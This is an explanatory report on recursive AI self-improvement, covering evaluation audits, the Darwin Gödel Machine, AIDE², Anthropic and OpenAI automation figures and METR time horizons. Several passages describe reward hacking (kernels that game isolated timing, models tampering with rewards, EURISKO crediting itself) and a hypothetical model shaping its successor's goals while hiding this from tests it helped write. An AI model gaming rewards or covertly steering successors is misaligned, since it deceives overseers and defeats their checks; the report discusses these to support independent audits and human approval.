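Fresh test tasks show which changes scored well by luck, but they don't help if the grader is wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore distinguish the signal that guides a loop from an audit of what the loop produced. A proper audit needs tasks that nobody used to select changes and a grader that doesn't share the first grader's systematic errors. They cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

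Audits are often weaker than this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 22% audited two or more reruns of the whole loop. For the other 78%, it is hard to know whether another run would have produced any gain. Reruns are expensive, which probably explains much of why they are uncommon, and they would be far more expensive for a frontier model.

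Better statistics can fix part of the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also describe a method by Sun and colleagues for deciding when to accept a change. In live experiments, existing evaluation frameworks wrongly accepted changes in up to 20.7% of cases, and the new method cut this to zero. But such methods guard only against chance and the overuse of test data, not against a company choosing the wrong thing to measure.

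Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Systems with stronger evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement. This is a good reason to expect fast progress on kernels, which can largely be evaluated by timing them and testing their correctness, and slower progress on choosing research directions.

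*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) identifies two situations in which evaluation is particularly hard. In one, people know what success would look like but must wait a long time or spend a lot to see it, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the other, the current evaluator can't detect an idea's value at all, because the value depends on later work the idea makes possible. Both can arise in AI research. A new architecture might do slightly worse than the old one in small models and much better in large ones. A loop that tests only small models would always reject the new architecture, and nobody would notice the mistake.

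### How a successor can inherit flaws

When a model helps make its successor, it can pass on faults as well as skills. Suppose a company's reward signal slightly favours answers that sound confident. The current model learns to sound confident even when it is wrong. It then writes training examples for its successor in the same tone, helps design the successor's rewards, and gives higher marks to confident answers. Fixing the original reward signal would no longer remove the fault, because it is also in the data, the new rewards and the judgments.

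Several parts of this scenario have already occurred in experiments. Research cited by Chen, Zhu and Zheng shows that models acting as judges favour longer answers and their own answers. When models train repeatedly on model-generated data, their output can become less varied or worse. Models that learned to game easily exploited training environments have gone on to tamper with the reward itself, which suggests that rewarding one bad behaviour can lead to more serious ones.

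Flaws in goals can spread in the same way. If a model has learned to prioritize passing review over being right, its examples and judgments will tend to teach its successor the same priority unintentionally. It would be worse if a model deliberately shaped its successor to share its goals. Such a model would also have a reason to hide what it was doing from the tests, and it might have helped write them.

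The obvious defence is a check that doesn't depend on the suspect model. Suppose one grader misses 20% of faulty training examples. Adding another grader that also misses 20%, but has unrelated weaknesses, would leave only 4% undetected. If the added grader is a copy of the first, it will miss the same examples, and 20% will still go undetected. A company that uses its newest model as author, grader and auditor may therefore have much less protection than the same number of independent checks would provide. Using models from different families helps, though they could share some faults if their developers trained them on similar data.

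Companies can also keep an old version frozen and compare each successor with it to find which update introduced a fault. Researchers have built a benchmark that uses this idea to trace safety failures to earlier updates. The comparison has to cover many generations, because ten changes that each look harmless can add up to a large one. The commentary in 虎嗅网 also proposes keeping experiment logs that nobody can alter, dividing the work so that no single system controls the whole loop, and requiring human approval before deploying any major change.

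All of these methods work best on faults that somebody has thought to look for. In the Opus experiment, Sonnet raised Opus's scores on fixed alignment tests, which is encouraging if those tests measure what Anthropic means by good behaviour. If they measure only part of it, the same procedure could produce a model that scores very well but still has a flaw the tests miss. People would have to find that flaw by examining the model in ways the loop had not optimised for, such as reading its work on real tasks or studying its internal activity.

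### Five levels of self-improvement

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, from institutions including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Lab, published "The Last AI Built by Humans". The paper sorts self-improving systems into five levels according to which decisions the AI makes. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and 爱范儿 summarise the levels as follows:

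| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next and what experience it needs |
| 4 | Turns feedback from its use in the world into lasting changes |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself, and passes the new process on to its successors |

These levels differ from Epoch AI's automation scale, which rates how much of a given task AI performs. An agent that wrote and ran all the code for someone else's training plan would rate highly on Epoch AI's scale but reach only Level 1 here.

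The researchers classified 491 existing papers and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5, the top level. Some work has already reached Level 5 because the researchers distinguish structural Level 5 from effective Level 5, a distinction that *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) discusses. A system is structurally at Level 5 if it changes its improvement process and later versions inherit and use the change. It is effectively at Level 5 only if the change also leads to better successors, on comparable budgets and under independent assessment. A small program that rewrites its own search procedure can meet the structural condition without getting better at improving itself.

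A swap test can show whether a new improvement procedure is better than the old one. Researchers give both procedures the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. Without a common starting point, a successor might be better only because it started from a better model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points on matched budgets.

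Even an effective Level 5 system might not be a closed loop. According to The Rundown AI, the scheme allows people at every level to set objectives, protect the tests, grant resources and veto releases. The loop stays open if each successor needs a person's approval. It is closed if the process continues unless someone intervenes, and human control then depends on noticing a problem in time.

Full closure for a frontier model would therefore mean that a system chose its own improvements, ran and judged the experiments, and trained and deployed a successor without needing a person, and that the successor then did the same. The second generation matters because the first might succeed by using up ideas and tools that people had left behind. A swap test between the two would show whether the successor was also better at the job. People could still build the chips and power stations. *How Could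 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this in its definition of autonomous self-improvement, provided that anyone claiming such self-improvement specifies where and how much people are still involved.

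## What have small self-improving systems achieved so far?

Nobody has built a fully closed loop for a frontier model, but researchers have closed much smaller ones. Many of these descend from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Alongside its ordinary work, the machine runs a proof searcher. This program looks for a mathematical proof that rewriting the machine's code would give it higher expected utility (its average success at whatever goal its designers set) than leaving the code alone. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* points out that, with such a proof, the machine can even replace the proof searcher. In principle, it could therefore get better at finding improvements.

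The design has never become practical. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems that followed, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test changes instead of proving that they help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of giving a coding agent an extra tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly obvious improvement depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another, so the practical way to find out whether it helps is to try it. Testing provides less certainty than proof because it gives only a noisy estimate on particular tasks, and everything then depends on the evaluator.

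### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 began with one simple coding agent, consisting of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so only the scaffold could improve. A round on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, went like this:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, including poor ones.
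2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of one of the parent's failures and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. The software adds the new agent to the archive if it works, even if it scores below its parent.

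The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks but has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are about equally likely to be picked. This patience with weak agents paid off. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent dipped below its parent's score at rounds 4 and 56 before going on to beat everything earlier.

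After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection. The gain on the full benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, as one would expect if some of the selected improvements were partly due to luck. The changes were fairly mundane. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

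Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced performance the most. The third row is more relevant to recursion because it shows a version in which the agent making the improvements stayed fixed while the agents it modified got better. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain didn't require self-modification.

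The remaining 11 points could come from better improvers, and one other result supports this. About 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% in the control, where the original agent made every edit. But a full run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, against $10,000 for the control. Some of the extra cost probably arose because the full system produced more working agents, which meant more long evaluations. Spending another $12,000 on the control might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had already tapered off early in its run.

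The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, two Claude models gained only a little over one percentage point each from the scaffold evolved on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot result seems weak support for that claim.

### Successors that choose better parents or edit the improver

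An agent that scores well does not necessarily produce descendants that score well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, therefore rates each agent by the combined results of its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine chooses which agent to extend next by drawing a plausible success rate for each agent's family from the results so far and favouring the highest draw, so families with few tests still get a chance. The machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of the descendant-based rating would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has only estimates, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it an approximation to the ideal. Recent additions to this line of systems include *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

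The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a central part that no agent could edit, the procedure its designers wrote to turn failures into suggestions. The agents could still improve with this part fixed because their task and self-modification both involved coding, so getting better at one helped with the other. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at rewriting its own code as a result.

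*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed this restriction by putting two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. Although the system was not designed specifically for coding, it gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where earlier systems struggled unless people customised them. The meta agents added features to their own procedure, such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. The main experiments still kept the models, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

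### AIDE² and its eight-day run

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², which it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The fullest account is a September paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The announcement and the paper describe the same work, so they are one piece of evidence. Noqta's summary of the announcement, *AIDE²* (2026), gives the same eight days, two models and seven improved agents as the paper. Some figures changed between July and September, probably because Weco repeated or rescored some tests.

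AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries edits until the money runs out. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including how it searches and what goes into its prompts. The inner agent sees public scores while it works. The outer loop grades it on private ones, from data the inner agent never sees:

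g = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T

Here s₁ is the private score of the agent's submitted solution to the first task, and so on for all T tasks. The tasks cover machine learning engineering, contest-style algorithm problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade with the same budgets, so it can't win by using more resources.

During the run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by the production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the run that accepted seven may have been lucky.

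The starting agent, AIDE₀, always builds on its best solution so far and puts its whole history into its drafting and improvement prompts. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, produced at step 85, switches between five drafting styles, some cautious and some aggressive. Every five steps, it tries to improve its best solution in a different style. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which shrinks its prompts by a factor of 7 to about 50, depending on the benchmark, and leaves money for more attempts.

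Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in selection:

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests, performance rating) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests, percentile from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
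| FML-Bench (improvement on research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The gains over the starting agent look real. Weather forecasting is the most convincing case, because the selection tasks contained nothing like it and both evolved agents reached nearly the same solution in every run. The evidence that the final agent outperforms human work is weaker. On FML-Bench, the difference between it and Weco's own agent is within the error bars. On ALE-Bench, it beat Weco's agent, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Weco's agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent that the run started from.

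A better scaffold may also matter less when the model is stronger. On MLE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well with the original scaffold and the evolved one. On ALE-Bench, however, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash with the evolved scaffold beat the much stronger Fable 5 with the original.

The private grades were necessary. About a quarter of the rewrites that the outer loop graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores, so a loop that relied on those scores could have accepted many false gains. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes an early example of this kind of problem in EURISKO, a 1981 program that wrote and rated its own rules. One rule earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

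Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. Agents sped up kernels timed in isolation, and the researchers then ran those kernels in real training programs. They counted a case as hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected agents for less hacking, but 32% is still high, and the test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and training program.

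The evolved agent is hard to understand, and its developers can't say which of its parts help. One safeguard against lucky scores never changed a choice in the held-out runs. A larger limitation is that the agents being improved did none of the improving. Weco's human-built agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, ran the outer loop for all eight days. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the one the next round edits, but that is true of any search that builds on its best result so far.

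### Systems that also train the model

Unlike the systems described so far, SEAL, a method that MIT researchers published in 2025, changed the model's weights. A language model wrote its own training examples, trained on them, and received a reward if the trained version did better on a test. Over time it got better at writing examples it could learn from, though people still supplied the source material and the tests.

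*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, combines training with a search over programs. Its developers assembled 5,758 machine learning tasks that software can run and score, and used them to train an existing open model in four operations: drafting a program, improving it, debugging it and combining it with another. Training gave more weight to programs that scored well when run. The trained model then uses the same four operations in long searches, so what it learned in training helps the search directly.

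Training raised the medal rate from 39% to 61% in the same scaffold on a 22-contest version of MLE-Bench, with 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. A stronger scaffold raised it to 71%. On NatureBench Lite, a benchmark the developers held out, the system matched the best known result on 50% of tasks, and swapping in the trained model raised this to 70%.

These are large gains for a small model, and the matched comparisons make it fairly clear that training caused them. But they come from only one iteration of the loop, and the developers describe their work only as a step towards recursive self-improvement.

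### Do agents change how models learn?

Many of the improvements so far are to how an agent searches, remembers or edits files. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of any compounding would have to come from better training algorithms. A faster kernel eventually reaches the limits of the chip, while every later training run can use a better learning method.

In one study, agents received ten research codebases, each with its own training method, and had four hours on one chip to improve the method. They could check their ideas as often as they liked on a practice measure that took little compute. The submitted code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours and was scored on a test that the agents had been unable to use. A score of 0.1 means the submission only matched the original code, and 1.0 is a perfect result. Six systems, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and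 GPT-5.6 Sol at several levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. Of 290 attempts, 124 produced either a worse result than the original code or no usable result.

Of the 263 submissions that made a classifiable change, 141 only adjusted settings such as the learning rate, the length of training or which saved version to keep, without altering how the model learns. The other 122 changed the training objective, the source of feedback, the update rule or the data. They scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems were more likely to try changing the algorithm, so the changes themselves may not have caused the higher scores. More reasoning effort raised the share of such attempts from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

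The best submissions were inventive. One agent had to combine 72 trained models into one. It built a tool that could test a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare five ways of combining them. Other agents replaced reinforcement learning on a puzzle with training on optimal moves and got perfect scores.

The average of 0.166 probably makes the agents look worse than they are, because a score of 1.0 often requires something no real model could achieve, such as predicting text without error. The more informative result is that over half the submissions stuck to tuning, even though the instructions asked for a better training algorithm. Newer models may already do better.

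Karpathy's autoresearch shows the same tendency on a smaller scale. It gives an agent one training file to edit freely, runs each version for five minutes and keeps changes that improve the score. The agent could redesign the network or the optimiser, but a study cited by Chi and colleagues found that its edits behaved like a search over settings, and did worse than two older algorithms built for such searches. Autoresearch is also not recursive by itself, since it improves a training program, not the agent.

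### Does the improved system make a better improver?

An AI system can improve for many rounds without getting any better at making improvements. To find out whether it has, researchers need to run the swap test described earlier. Write G(I, S, B) for the gain that improver I achieves when it starts from system S with budget B. If I′ is the improved version of I, then recursion has helped only if

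G(I′, S, B) > G(I, S, B)

over enough repeated runs to rule out luck. A single success would still not show acceleration.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's control with a fixed editor comes close to this test. The self-editing version scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot. This result is suggestive at best, because the two versions built up separate archives and the self-editing one cost more than twice as much.

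Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have perhaps the best positive evidence. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to produce new agents for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents remained good at producing agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes improvements, rather than the part that does the task. So the meta agent had learned something useful about improving agents, but the researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

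Weco ran the most direct comparison, which it calls the "ignition test". AIDE₄₇ ran the outer loop for 50 steps in three separate runs, trying to improve a copy of itself. The human-built agent also did three 50-step runs from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, which would be a substantial advantage if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and say a definitive version would be prohibitively expensive. The experiment also didn't put AIDE₀ in the outer loop, so it can't show whether AIDE₄₇ is a better improver than the agent it descends from. According to Noqta, Weco concluded in July that the system is "not near an intelligence explosion".

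AI4AI-Bench doesn't address the question, because none of its agents goes on to improve another agent. In a September 2026 review of the wider field, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that some systems have become better at producing later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration.

The gains also seem to level off. From AIDE₀ to AIDE₄₇, scores rose by 177 points on ALE-Bench, 0.052 on MLE-Bench, 0.536 on WeatherBench 2 and 4.7 percentage points on FML-Bench. Over the next 38 steps, to AIDE₈₅, the changes were +77, −0.008, −0.005 and +0.2 respectively, and only the ALE-Bench gain is clearly larger than the noise. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents late in its 80 rounds, but its developers leave open whether a longer run would have kept finding them.

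The flattening could mean that the systems ran out of good ideas, or only that the tests could no longer detect improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can detect. It describes a new method, which Srikanth and colleagues also cite, meant to get past that limit by improving the evaluators along with the agents. This might keep progress going for longer, but it would also make progress harder to measure, because a score from round 80 would not be comparable to a score from round 1.

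## How much of the work of AI research can models now do?

A system that rewrites its own scaffold for eight days does only a small part of the work of an AI company's research staff. Frontier models can do much more. When the goal is clear and software can check the result, the best models now match or beat skilled people. They are much weaker at choosing the goal. At OpenAI, models working without help still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher a few hours.

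Controlled tests and company records give rather different impressions of models' ability to do AI research. Controlled tests allow fair comparisons because every model gets the same task, but their designers tend to pick tasks that are easy to score. Company records cover real work, but the companies decide what to measure and publish.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known controlled measure is METR's time horizon. METR collects a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its original method, the curve is

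p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length, measured in a person's time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may work for much less time than h.

A long horizon doesn't make a model reliable. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1 (an invented value). The model then succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks, 90% of tasks that take about four and a half hours, and 99% of 24-minute tasks. A company that wants to use the work without checking it should care most about the 99% figure.

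Models' time horizons have grown very fast. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold under the older trend of doubling every seven months.

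The newest time horizon values are also the least certain. To measure a time horizon of one week, METR needs tasks that take people much longer than a week, and having experts complete them is expensive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update relies on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks. People are often wrong about how long their own projects will take, so I expect these estimates to be fairly rough.

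The tasks are also mostly ones that software can score. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, so a week-long horizon on such tasks may be weak evidence that a model can do a week of open-ended research.

### Experiments with a goal set in advance

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The released model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The average speed-up rose from about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speed-up.

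The speedups are mainly useful for comparing models. Each model had the same code and the same checks, and the result went from slightly below the human benchmark to far above it in 11 months. Anthropic itself warns against concluding that Claude can make its real training runs 52 times faster, since the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already tuned the code for a frontier run. The figure also doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a researcher, because a person given a month might get well past a fourfold speedup.

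Anthropic has also tried giving agents a whole research project. The problem came from AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? (People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.) The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

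Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using about 800 hours of combined agent time and $18,000 of computing power. The agents came up with hypotheses, designed every experiment, tested their hypotheses and shared their findings. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The agents had about ten times as many hours as the researchers, if the researchers worked a normal week. So the experiment doesn't show that an hour of agent time is worth more than an hour of a researcher's, though at about $22 an hour it may not need to be. A more serious problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found tricks that suited the models and data in the experiment, which often happens when many ideas are tried against one score. Or the methods may have been sound but worked only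 at small scale. Either way, a company that wanted a better way to train its products would still have had much of the work to do.

### Choosing the next step

Both of those exercises came with a goal, so Anthropic's staff tested judgment more directly using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. They showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

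The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it was 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which the researcher chose badly, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

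The strong moments also provide a check on the judge. If it simply liked suggestions from other Claude models, they should have done well on both sets. And the two sets together give a rough idea of what it would take for the model to be better overall. Let w be the share of decisions at which the researcher chooses badly, and assume that all the others are strong. The model then has the better idea in a fraction

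0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of cases, which is above one half only if w is more than about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong at over two-thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely. Real decisions don't divide this neatly, and the calculation ignores ties, but the model would need to do much better on the strong moments before anyone could sensibly let it run an investigation alone.

METR's November update is further evidence of this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may be hard to please, and it would help to know how many proposals from human applicants they would have liked. Still, designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and this result suggests that models do it poorly.

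### Who writes Anthropic's code?

Inside companies, code is the easiest output to count. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the lines of code merged into production at Anthropic. The company's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, but began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster once agents could work alone for longer. This timing makes it fairly clear that the agents caused most of the rise.

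If output is eight times the old level and a fifth of it isn't Claude's, that fifth alone is 1.6 times what engineers used to write. Engineers are probably not typing more than they did in 2024, so machines probably wrote much of that fifth too. Anthropic says it includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that its tracking misses.

Neither figure measures how much more research gets done. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, and an agent adds 400 lines of tests, charts and small tools. The AI share is now 80% and the number of lines has risen fivefold, but the engineer's main project may be no further along. A writer at Redwood Research made this argument about a 90% share, guessing that it would less than double engineers' productivity because AI makes very low-value code easy to produce. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure almost certainly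 overstates the gain.

Some of the extra work is valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic got a more reliable system, but it didn't save four years of labour, because nobody would have spent that long on the fixes.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at what its staff ask for. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decides which sessions count as successes, and staff may give Claude different work as it improves. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.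 Many at Anthropic think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, but others disagree.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers research and development as a whole. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude examined how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude then assigned a level on Epoch AI's automation scale.

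The share of work at AL4 (AI leads) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI collaborates) or higher, but none had yet reached AL5.

By these numbers, at least 64% of the work was at AL3, one level below the headline category. If the rater wrongly moved a tenth of that work up a level, the 26% figure would be more than six points too high. A modest improvement in the models could also move a lot of work up a level at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore less dramatic than it looks, though even a strict rater would probably have found a large change.

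Using Claude to rate Claude is the index's obvious weakness. The rater depends on internal records, many of which agents may have written. If Claude tends to describe its work as more complete than it was, another Claude may well repeat the error in its rating. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the index from inside the company. That should help, but only if they can publish more of their findings than METR could after its October assessment.

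The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the index weights tasks by human working time. If that means the time people spend on a task now, a task will count for less as AI takes it over, and the index will understate automation. Weighting by the time people would need without AI avoids this, but that time has to be estimated rather than measured.

### What OpenAI's agents do all day

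OpenAI has published two reports on its own research staff, *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI give the second report's main figures.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 a day per researcher |
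| Daily agent use, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent workdays per human workday means 24.8 hours of combined agent time, including the time of agents that other agents launch. This doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people, because the total also includes time an agent spends repeating the same mistake.

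The dollar figures value usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and they can rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model or because a model starts writing more. The volume of text is no better a measure of how much work gets done. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role, though legal staff presumably didn't complete 13 times as much work. The figures do show that researchers find agents useful enough to keep several running at once.

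The success rates are better evidence of ability. They at least roughly doubled in seven months, but EconoTimes relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could have a large effect. If agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones and never improved, their overall success rate would still rise from 35% to 50% if researchers went from delegating equal numbers of each to delegating four easy tasks for every hard one. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because people give harder work to a tool they trust, and OpenAI did see researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year.

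In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Research produces many uncertain outcomes, so the success rates probably describe its more clear-cut parts. People also steered much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

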